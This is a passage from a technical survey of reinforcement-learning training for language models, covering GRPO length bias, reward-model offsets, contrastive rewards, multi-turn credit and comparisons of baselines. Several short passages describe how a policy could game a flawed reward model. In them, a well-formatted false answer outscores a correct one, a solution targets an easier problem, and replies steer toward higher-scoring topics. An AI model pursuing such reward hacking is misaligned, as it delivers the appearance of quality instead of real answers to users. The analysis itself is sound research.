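| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 45% | −0.0001 | −0.000045 |

Under the same simplified update as before, short right answers gain as much share as short wrong answers lose, so the overall share of short answers does not change at first. This holds at any success rate, as long as right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths. It contradicts another claim in the same paper, that low accuracy makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter. That claim does not account for the baseline, which makes the penalty for each wrong answer small on prompts where wrong answers are common.

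According to the paper, the effect should be larger in GSPO, a variant that is based on the probability of the whole response and clips many more tokens than GRPO. In any real model, the same parameters produce every response, so a tendency to write longer failed responses could also make successful ones longer.

There is little direct evidence for the predicted pattern. *R$^2$PO* (2026) measured the length of responses to 100 school mathematics problems before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The growth in wrong answers matches the prediction, but it is small, and the paper did not compare it with a GRPO run without length averaging.

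In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on only the wrong responses or only the right ones. Length averaging should make answers longer in the first case and shorter in the second. Cutting the output limit at test time from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.9 points when it had trained on wrong responses and by 1.3 points when it had trained on right ones. The larger drop would fit the prediction if it reflects longer answers. Mu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to right responses helping the model fit its training conditions, and they report that their findings hold despite the length bias.

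### Growth without length averaging

Responses also get longer when the loss is not divided by each response's length. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, responses got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a token average and saw response length grow steadily throughout training.

That growth depended on how many updates they made with each batch of responses. When they generated responses for 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 prompts at a time, responses became shorter during training and test scores fell. When they used each batch of 64 prompts for a single update, responses became longer and scores remained stable. Training on responses from an earlier version of the model can thus reverse the trend in length under the same averaging rule.

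*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that responses lengthen mainly because GRPO gives every token the same credit and then scales it by length, not because the model learns to reason better. Of these two steps, only the scaling by length changes the objective. Equal credit for all tokens adds noise but no bias, so it does not in itself favour long answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, can be used to check how much the bias explains. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with the base model's. The average length of right answers rose from 621 to 4,965 characters, and that of wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, so wrong answers remained about 1.7 times as long as right ones. Length averaging alone should have shortened the right answers and raised that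 ratio.

However, the trained model solves harder problems than the base model did, and these need longer solutions. The comparison would be stronger if it tracked right and wrong answers to the same questions. Even so, an eightfold increase in right answers is hard to explain unless longer reasoning helps.

### When longer answers improve accuracy

A reward of 1 or 0 does not penalize length, so training can lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps, even with an unbiased loss. Nohara and colleagues tested this by adding length penalties of different strengths and comparing the resulting models. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

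The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. With a token average and no length penalty, its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens and 19.5 per cent were correct. With a penalty that was stronger on easy problems, the best model averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7 per cent. On the harder AIME 2025, however, accuracy rose with length over almost the entire range, from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. The useful length depends on the problems, so a rise in average length does not show whether training has made answers too long.

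Doubling the test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not remove the decline for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, so running out of tokens was not the main cause.

Nohara and colleagues found that as answers got longer, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising. But individual answers also varied more around the most common one. Past a certain length, this extra variation outweighed the improvement for a user who takes a single answer, though a user who samples many answers and takes the most common one could still benefit.

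## When the reward model scores the context instead of the answer

Even with an unbiased loss, training can only move the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The score should measure how well a response answers its prompt, but part of it may depend on the prompt alone, and part on the form of the response regardless of the prompt. A group baseline completely removes the part that depends on the prompt alone, but it leaves the errors caused by form. In tasks with several turns, the policy also writes part of the context, so the choice of baseline affects which turn receives the credit.

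### Why learned rewards carry prompt offsets

To train a reward model on choices between two responses to the same prompt, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. It converts the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 11 and 10 predict that people prefer the first response 73 per cent of the time, and so do scores of 1 and 0. Any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference, so every choice of c(x) fits the data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves the same for rankings of more than two responses.

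The offset therefore depends on incidental details of training, such as the network's initial parameters and which features of the prompt happen to affect its output. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that such shifts can set the share of reward variance between prompts to any value from 0 to just below 1 without changing the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt. High accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs is thus no evidence that a reward model's offsets are small.

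Other training methods do determine the offset. If a reward model learns to reproduce numerical ratings, its loss penalizes any shift away from the prompt's mean rating, so the offset reflects the raters, including any generosity towards particular prompts. If the model learns to predict whether an answer is correct, its average score on a prompt estimates the success rate on that prompt.

The Bradley–Terry loss does determine the gap between two scores. A gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of annotators are predicted to prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. But the gap measures how consistently people choose one response, not how much better that response is. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley–Terry formula from the assumption that annotators' biases have the same spread on every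 prompt. If judgements of poems vary twice as much as judgements of calculations, the same difference in quality produces half as large a score gap for poems.

### What centring removes and what it keeps

A simple model of a learned reward includes both effects:

R(x, y) = offset(x) + scale(x) × quality(x, y)

Here quality uses the same units for all prompts. Subtracting the group's mean reward M leaves

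R_i − M = scale(x) × (quality_i − mean quality of the group)

Subtracting the average score of each prompt's responses removes the offset exactly but leaves the scale. Subtracting one overall average b instead leaves offset(x) − b in every response's score. In the table, prompt A has an offset of 10 and a scale of 1, and prompt B has an offset of 2 and a scale of 4. For each prompt, the better response has a quality of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5.

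| Response | Raw reward | Minus overall mean | Minus group mean | Then divided by group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 10.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| A, worse | 9.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, better | 4 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| B, worse | 0 | −6 | −2 | −1 |

Using the overall mean as the baseline gives the better response to B a negative advantage and the worse response to A a positive one. These errors cancel in the expected gradient but add a lot of noise. The signs are correct with the group mean, and B has four times the influence of A. If people agree more about B, the extra influence partly reflects more reliable data.

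The offset doesn't change the optimal policy either. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π₀, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β). The offset multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and normalizing the probabilities cancels it.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt changes PPO's policy update, whereas an update based only on the difference between two responses' rewards stays the same. The offset does change PPO's update on a particular batch if the critic has not yet learned it, but the average update stays the same as long as PPO uses each batch once. If PPO makes several updates per batch, an offset that turns every advantage positive can also change the average update, because PPO's clipping rule treats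 positive and negative advantages differently.

### Contrastive rewards

A run that samples one response per prompt has no group to average over. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, remove the offset with stored responses instead. Before training, they sample k responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them. During PPO training, they subtract the mean of these scores:

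R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − (1/k) Σ R(x, y_j)

Like ReMax's greedy baseline, this cancels the offset exactly and adds no bias, but it requires no extra generation during training. However, the stored scores come from the starting model, so the baseline becomes outdated as the policy improves. Sampling noise in the stored scores also adds 1/k of the within-prompt variance at the start of training (100 per cent for k = 1 and 20 per cent for k = 5).

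PPO already subtracts a critic's prediction. If that prediction were exact, lowering all of a prompt's rewards by a constant would lower the prediction by the same constant and leave the advantages unchanged. Any benefit from subtracting the constant must therefore come from making the critic's task easier or from something else that changed at the same time.

Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with k = 5. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdict was a tie or changed with the order. The table compares contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO.

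| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% | 17.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 18.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% | 28.0 |
| PKU safety dialogues | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% | 6.1 |

The summary figures add up to 103 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong. The paper also gives the lead on helpful dialogue as 23.0 in its main comparison, but the figures behind that lead are identical to its figures for DPO on summaries and are probably a copying error. The first three tasks used about 100 prompts each, so the leads have a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points.

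Two independent reward models also scored the contrastive version higher, but by different margins. On the Anthropic dialogues, one rated it above PPO 54.4 per cent of the time and the other 77.2 per cent. With a Mistral model, contrastive rewards cut the success rate from 11.6 to 4.3 per cent for attacks meant to elicit dangerous answers, while the general MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.88 to 6.90.

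Storing more responses seemed to help. On helpful dialogue, the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one stored response to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five, as expected if noise in the baseline matters. The results for summaries are unclear because the paper lists gains with one and three responses, but the win and loss rates it prints for them would put PPO ahead.

Shen and colleagues also changed how they scaled the reward. They stopped dividing by a running standard deviation, which had kept growing and shrinking the rewards, and multiplied the contrastive reward by

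λ = running mean of R / running mean of R′

This reintroduces the offset through λ. If the mean score is 8 and the mean contrastive reward is 0.5, λ is 16, but adding 10 to every score raises it to 36. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the starting model, the mean contrastive reward in the denominator is close to zero. A larger λ also makes the penalty for drifting from the starting model weaker relative to the reward. The comparisons with PPO do not separate the effect of this multiplier from that of the subtraction.

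The theoretical case for the subtraction is weaker than the experimental one. A valid baseline cannot reweight prompts in the expected gradient. Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from a formula they prove for the mean contrastive reward, that the subtraction gives less weight to prompts that are hard or that the reward model scores unreliably. Suppose the reward model passes a share c₀ of bad responses and fails a share c₁ of good ones. These errors shrink the expected score gap between a good and a bad response from 1 to 1 − c₀ − c₁, with or without the subtraction.

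### Where offsets still do harm

Offsets cause errors whenever code compares scores from different prompts. In the table with prompts A and B, selecting the better-scoring half of the responses for further training would keep both responses to A, including the worse one, and discard the good response to B. Picking the best response to each prompt, as RAFT does, avoids the problem.

Sorting prompts by average score has the same weakness. Shen and colleagues report that contrastive rewards helped most on "challenging" prompts, which they identified by the starting model's low average scores. Some of those prompts may have scored low because of a low offset rather than because they were hard.

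Several common steps in training code also depend on the offset:

- **Scaling by the batch.** The standard deviation of the raw rewards for A and B is 4.26, compared with 1.46 after group centring. Dividing by the raw figure makes the updates about a third as large, and the divisor changes with the mix of prompts.
- **Clipping rewards.** If the code limits rewards to 5 before centring, both responses to A score 5 and their group falls silent.
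- **Tracking the average reward.** If A's share of the prompts rises from half to three quarters, the mean reward rises from 6 to 8 without any change in the policy.

A fixed threshold for accepting an answer or passing it to a larger model has the same problem at deployment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities before applying a threshold.

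Another remedy, which Sun and colleagues argue for, is to change the training data by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. The loss then depends on c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the data determine the difference between offsets. The offsets become meaningful because a prompt with mostly good responses will tend to have high scores. This doesn't directly benefit a run with a group baseline, because centring would remove the offset anyway.

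### A reward that depends only on the prompt

In the limiting case, the reward model ignores the response and R(x, y) = c(x). All responses to a prompt get the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. The baseline proof shows that the expected gradient is zero with any valid baseline or with none, but individual updates differ widely.

Without a baseline, each update with a positive c(x) raises the log-probability of whatever response the policy sampled. In the one-parameter example with a success rate of 0.5, a constant reward of 10 makes each response contribute +5 or −5. The average over four responses has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5. The policy therefore drifts at random and can come to favour one response that earns no more reward than the others. If the baseline b is an overall average or comes from a poorly trained critic, the remaining noise is proportional to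 the error |c(x) − b|.

With a group baseline, every advantage is zero because all responses to the same prompt get the same reward, so the reward contributes no gradient. If the loss also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, only that penalty updates the policy, pulling it back toward the starting model.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is safe only if the scores are exactly equal. If rounding or another small error separates them by 0.001, the division turns the error into a full-size update, as with the near-ties described earlier.

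### Reward models that barely use the question

The opposite failure is a score that depends on the response but hardly on the prompt. Two responses to the same question can then receive different scores for reasons unrelated to the question, and centring preserves that difference.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on mathematics problems. They used reward models trained on correctness labels, of two kinds. An outcome reward model scores the complete solution, and a process reward model scores each step, of which they used the last score. They altered the input in several ways:

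- **Truncation.** They removed the question, the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.
- **Shuffling.** They paired each solution with a question from another problem.
- **Number-changing.** They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

They first measured how far each change moved the score. Among the truncations, removing the question generally moved it least, and leaving only the final answer moved it most. Among the changes to the question, removing it again had the smallest effect, shuffling it had a moderate one, and changing its numbers had the largest, especially on the school problems in GSM8K. The paper plots these results as error distributions.

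With a group baseline, however, a change in score affects training only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. If removing the question lowered all of a prompt's scores by 0.3, subtracting the baseline would cancel the change. A Bradley–Terry model would make the measure even harder to interpret because, as *Poolwise* points out, moving a response to another prompt also swaps one arbitrary offset for another.

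The tests of ranking are more informative. Of the changes Xu and colleagues made to the input, removing the question changed a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model's ranking of the solutions least, and removing the first half of the steps changed it more. They also had reward models pick the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with eight solutions per problem. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions for the first two columns, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote those for the third.

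| Input to the reward model | Llama outcome model | Llama process model | Skywork process model, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 24.8% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% | 66.7% |
| Question removed | 32.2% | 31.1% | 65.8% |
| First half of steps removed | 32.2% | 30.8% | 66.2% |
| Second half of steps removed | 32.6% | 29.7% | 64.3% |
| Question from another problem | 24.0% | 23.2% | 64.4% |

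Without the question, the Llama outcome model keeps 7.4 points of the 10.4-point gain from selection, so it ranks solutions mostly by what is in the solutions themselves. This may not be very alarming, because a solution often restates the problem's numbers, and an arithmetic slip is visible without the question. Removing the question also reduced this model's gain as much as removing half the steps did, which does not support the claim that the question matters less.

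Pairing solutions with the wrong question eliminated the benefit of selection for all three models in the table. A reward model that ignored the question would have ranked the solutions just as well as before. This result and the models' sensitivity to changed numbers suggest that their scores depend on whether the question and solution match, and on the solution alone when the question is missing. It is reasonable to conclude that reward models assess consistency more than correctness, but saying that these models ignore the question overstates the result.

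In the shuffled condition, every candidate belonged to the wrong question, so the experiment did not test groups in which some solutions match the question and others do not. That case matters most for reinforcement learning, because a policy could gain reward by writing a tidy solution to an easier problem than the one in the prompt.

### Scores that favour form

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of a reward model scoring form above content. The prompt asks why leaves change colour. One response is false, with a made-up "autumn hormone" as the explanation, but it uses bold text and several paragraphs. The other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX scores the false response slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

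This gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.4 per cent, close to an even split. It is also the smallest difference that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent between scores of this size, so rounding may have determined which response scored higher. An update that only subtracts the mean reward would barely change the policy. In a group of these two responses, also dividing by the standard deviation would give the false answer an advantage of +1.

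On the benchmark RewardBench, the reward model FsfairX picked the preferred response 95.1 per cent of the time when it was the longer of the two and 77.9 per cent when it was the shorter. Shinoda and colleagues found neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold text, exclamation marks and similar features, and fixed them at their median values. This raised the two figures only to 95.3 and 78.0 per cent. A penalty of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy to 85.1 per cent when the preferred response was shorter and lowered it to 93.5 per cent when it was longer. Overall accuracy rose from 86.7 to 89.7 per cent.

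Shinoda and colleagues also tested both methods in later training, using the reward models to label preference pairs and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them with DPO. With FsfairX, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7 to 51.2 per cent with the neuron method and fell to 46.9 with the length penalty. After correction for answer length, the penalty did better, with 44.0 per cent compared with 39.5 for the neuron method. Both methods adjust the reward in a way that depends on the response, so neither is a baseline. They change which responses the training favours, which is necessary here because the original ranking is wrong.

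### Tying the score back to the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make the reward depend more on the prompt. Their idea is that a response which addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt's meaning. The procedure, CARP, has three steps:

1. Convert each response into a sparse list of features, using a network that decomposes the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
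2. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, from those features. The training set has 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that accidents of style tend to average out.
3. Use the squared prediction error s(x, y) as a measure of how far the response strays from the prompt.

The reward model's training loss then replaces σ(r_c − r_r) with σ(r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r)), where the subscripts c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses and k sets the strength. To fit the same choices, the reward model must learn the ordinary reward minus k × s, which lowers the score of responses that stray from the prompt. Some prompts are harder to reconstruct from any response, but this shared part of s cancels in s_c − s_r, like any other prompt offset.

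The decoder preferred an original response to a version rewritten in a different style 87.7 per cent of the time. It did no better than chance at preferring chosen responses to rejected ones. It therefore cannot judge quality alone, but it adds information that human preferences do not contain. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent.

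A good refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response is much further from the prompt than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, a policy might also raise its score by repeating the question in its answer. The reported gains come from benchmarks of response pairs and from picking the best of several responses, neither of which trains a policy against the reward model.

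### When the policy writes part of its own context

In the cases so far, the prompt was fixed before the policy wrote anything. In a conversation, or when an agent browses the web, the context of the second turn includes the policy's first turn. A quantity that depends only on this later context is a valid baseline for the second turn but not for the first, because the first turn helped produce that context.

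Suppose a user gives a vague request. Half the time the policy asks a clarifying question, after which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it guesses what the user meant and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected reward is 0.55 at the first prompt. At the second turn, it is 0.8 if the policy asked and 0.3 if it guessed.

| First turn | Final result | Share | Reward minus first-prompt value | Reward minus second-turn value |
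|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | right | 40% | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| Asks | wrong | 10% | −0.55 | −0.8 |
| Guesses | right | 15% | +0.45 | +0.7 |
| Guesses | wrong | 35% | −0.55 | −0.3 |

With the first-prompt baseline, asking has an average advantage of +0.25 and guessing −0.25, so training favours asking. With the second-turn baseline, both averages are zero. If the code applies that baseline to the whole conversation, the first turn gets no credit for making success more likely. For the tokens of the second turn, though, this baseline is better, because it adds no bias and lowers the variance of the advantage from 0.25 to 0.19.

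The best arrangement therefore credits each turn with all the reward that follows it, minus a baseline equal to the value of the context just before that turn. If a conversation is split into separate prompts, each with its own group and reward, the first turn gets no credit for later rewards. This does no harm when the earlier turns come from a fixed dataset, because the policy did not write them.

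A first-prompt baseline keeps every effect of the first turn on the reward, including unwanted ones. Suppose the reward is the sum of a reward model's scores for each reply. If replies about holidays score around 10 and replies about taxes around 2, the policy can gain about 8 points per turn by changing the subject from taxes to holidays. In single-turn training this offset would cancel, because all responses to a prompt share it. Over several turns, the offset depends on the policy's first turn, so it becomes part of the objective, even though the Bradley–Terry data compared replies only within the same context and so never determined its size.

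No baseline can distinguish the reward gained by changing the subject from the reward gained by asking a clarifying question, because both actions raise the reward. Subtracting from each turn's score the average for its context would remove the incentive to change the subject, but also the credit for asking the question. The alternative is to fix the reward by having annotators compare whole conversations that start from the same prompt. Those comparisons determine which course of the conversation is better and leave only an offset for the first prompt undetermined.

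### Turn-level baselines for agents

Estimating the value of a later context is harder than estimating that of the first prompt, because each trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps, usually reaches a different context. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, exploit the exceptions. When an agent attempts the same task several times in a simulated environment, it often returns to the same web page or room. Their method, GiGPO, computes two advantages:

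- The episode advantage compares the total reward of a trajectory with the mean of its group, as GRPO does.
- The step advantage groups all actions taken in an identical state. It compares the later reward of each action, discounted by a factor γ per step, with the mean of that group.

The advantage of an action is A_episode + ω × A_step. *State2State* (2026) explains that ω controls the strength of the step-level credit. Both parts can be computed with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues report that leaving out the division makes training more stable in some difficult tasks.

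In the paper's example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one trajectory opens the wrong item, returns to the results page, opens the right item and succeeds. Another goes to the next page of results and fails. If the reward of 1 arrives with the final click and γ is 0.9, the discounted later rewards are 0.81 for opening the wrong item, 1 for the right one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives step advantages of +0.21, +0.40 and −0.60. These rank the actions correctly, but the wrong item still gets positive credit, and without discounting it would tie with the right one.

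This example also breaks the independence condition. The agent reached the right item after opening the wrong one, so the baseline for the earlier click includes a reward that the click influenced. The method also distorts credit by giving extra weight to decisions in states that recur, because states visited only once have a step advantage of zero. The episode advantage still credits early actions for steering the agent to a better state, wherever that state occurs.

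In tests with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9 per cent on WebShop. Grouping the states took almost no extra time.

Later methods try to use the same trajectories more fully. *PGPO* (2026) estimates the value of each recurring state and credits an action with the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state it left. In the vague-request example, asking would get 0.8 − 0.55 = +0.25 even in a conversation that failed. This resembles generalized advantage estimation at λ = 0, with the same risk of bias if the estimated values are wrong. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also pools steps with matching observations and connects them in a graph to compute step-level advantages. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated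 Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) instead assigns a reward to each turn and discounts later rewards, so a low discount factor weakens the credit for setting up a later success.

Grouping identical states suits web pages and simulated rooms better than conversations. Two free-form conversations almost never contain identical text, so nearly every state after the first prompt would form a group of one, and only the episode advantage would remain. The code could sample several continuations from the same later turn, but Feng and colleagues think doing this at every step would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

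## Choosing a setup and checking it in a training run

A developer setting up a training run has to choose a baseline, a divisor for the centred rewards and a rule for adding up token losses. Working through a small batch shows how much the baseline and divisor change an update, and experiments show how much of that difference remains in the trained model.

### One batch under three methods

Suppose a batch has three prompts with four responses each, and the reward is 1 or 0. The policy solves the hard prompt once, the medium prompt twice and the easy prompt four times. Batch-level scaling here subtracts each group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of all twelve centred rewards, which is 0.38. The table gives the advantages of right and wrong responses.

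| Prompt | Rewards | RLOO | GRPO | Batch-level scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.00 / −0.33 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.96 / −0.65 |
| Medium | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.67 / −0.67 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.31 / −1.31 |
| Easy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt's weight is the factor in front of the difference between the mean gradients of its right and wrong responses.

| Method | Hard | Medium | Easy | Hard prompt's share |
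|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 43% |
| GRPO | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| Batch-level scaling | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0 | 43% |

RLOO and batch-level scaling split the weight between the prompts in the same way, and GRPO gives the hard prompt only three percentage points more. The overall scale differs more, by a factor of almost two between RLOO and batch-level scaling, but the learning rate and the Adam optimizer can offset that. If the code drops the silent group before computing the batch's standard deviation, the divisor rises to 0.47 and both weights fall by 18 per cent, so their ratio stays the same.

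"Batch normalization" can also mean subtracting the mean of the whole batch and dividing by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, as the formula in *Part I* does. Here the mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every right response gets +0.85 and every wrong one gets −1.18, whatever its prompt. The four responses to the easy prompt all get a positive advantage, although none was better than the others. This puts the prompt's difficulty back into the signal as noise, so a developer should check which mean the code subtracts.

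The methods differ much more with graded scores. If a reward model scores the four responses to the easy prompt 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the last response gets an advantage of −0.01 from RLOO, −0.02 from batch-level scaling and −1.73 from GRPO. GRPO therefore gives this near-tie as much weight as the hard prompt.

### Experiments on the divisor

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter base model OLMo-2 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each run took 80 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 responses per question. GRPO with both of its divisions reached an accuracy of 0.526 with one random seed. Removing both divisions gave 0.529 with one seed and 0.544 with another. Across the four variants tested, the two-seed averages ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, and the seeds of a single variant differed by up to 0.018.

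Hou notes that Dr. GRPO came out ahead on both seeds, as the derivations predict. But the derivations concern the objective, not the speed of learning, and the lead is about as large as the evaluation error. The reference score matches the run's accuracy on 1,024 held-out questions, where a single score has a standard error of 0.016. (Using the same questions for every variant makes the error of a difference somewhat smaller.)

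The learning rate mattered far more. With one seed each, tripling it lowered the final accuracy from 0.526 to 0.372, and cutting it to about a third lowered it to 0.454.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports the largest comparison of divisors. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 48 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Results were similar whether they divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all. They chose the batch version, which they call theoretically sound and marginally better.

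They then changed one component of their final recipe at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Going back to normalizing by the group's standard deviation changed the estimated accuracy ceiling by no more than 0.02, the margin of error they derived from three repeated runs. Going back to averaging the loss within each response also kept the ceiling within that margin, so the benefit of averaging within each group, which they had found in the shorter runs, did not clearly carry over to these longer ones.

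*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's technical report on a reasoning model, compares the same three options but computes the wider divisor over a minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. It finds no significant difference in evaluation scores or in the growth of response length.

For right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, the choice of divisor has had little measurable effect at any scale tested. It had large effects with more complicated rewards, as in the forecasting experiments where models lost calibration and the tool-calling runs where they lost their output format.

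### Experiments on the critic

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO's critic with GRPO's group baseline in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 800 updates with three seeds, and a 4-billion-parameter one on computer-terminal tasks for 200 updates with one seed. Both methods used the same loss, and the number of responses or trajectories per update varied.

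| Task | Responses per update | Result on test benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 and 16 | Best critic version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Mathematics | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO level with or ahead of every critic version |
| Terminal | 128 and 512 | Critic ahead by up to 5.9 points |
| Terminal | 2,048 | All methods within 0.6 points |

They explain this by how closely an update points along the true gradient. If c is the cosine between a method's average update and the true gradient, and ν is the method's noise relative to the size of its average update, the expected cosine for a batch of B responses is approximately

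c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while a group baseline has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At 128 responses, the cosine is 0.50 for the critic and 0.34 for the group baseline. The two are equal at about 1,200 responses, and at 4,096 they are 0.78 and 0.90. The formula fitted measurements on simulated control tasks well, but Wei and colleagues did not test it on language models.

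In generalized advantage estimation, a lower λ makes the estimate depend more on the critic. They set λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens, which keeps the weight of the final reward at the first token near e^(−1/α) regardless of response length. This weight is 51 per cent for α = 1.5, 14 per cent for α = 0.5 and practically zero for α = 0.1. On mathematics, GRPO overtook only the version with α = 0.1.

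Two features of the design favour the critic. It received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the grading tests. PPO also needs no groups, so its 128 trajectories could cover up to 128 terminal tasks, compared with 8 for GRPO. Part of PPO's lead in small batches may therefore come from covering more tasks.

### What published recipes use

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training that subtracts the group's mean. The training does not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid difficulty bias, and it averages the loss over tokens to avoid length bias. The training code also uses a form of dynamic sampling. The report says experiments were too expensive to test all the algorithmic choices, so its recipe is weak evidence that these choices improve accuracy.

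The report's text divides the token average by the number of tokens in the batch, but its formula divides by the number in one prompt's group. Anyone copying the recipe should check which one the code uses.

*Magistral* divides advantages by the minibatch's standard deviation, because a separate divisor for each group would give more weight to easy and hard questions. The final recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* divides by the batch's standard deviation, drops silent groups without replacing them, and stops using a prompt once its past success rate reaches 0.9.

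*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes RLOO++, which computes leave-one-out advantages, subtracts their batch mean, divides by their batch standard deviation and rescales the result to a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, because leave-one-out advantages already sum to zero in every group.

All four recipes avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, but for theoretical reasons. The choice was tested for only two of them, and neither test showed a clear gain.

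### Why small or short runs rarely separate the variants

Random variation between runs can hide a real difference. If the final accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80 per cent probability takes about 16 runs of each variant, but most comparisons use one to three.

Small experiments also tend to use settings where the variants barely differ. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 by only a quarter. Answers from Hou's model averaged 106 to 136 tokens, so length averaging could affect the results less than it can when reasoning varies by thousands of tokens.

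A short run may also measure speed when the developer cares about the final level. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits the success rate R after C GPU-hours with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

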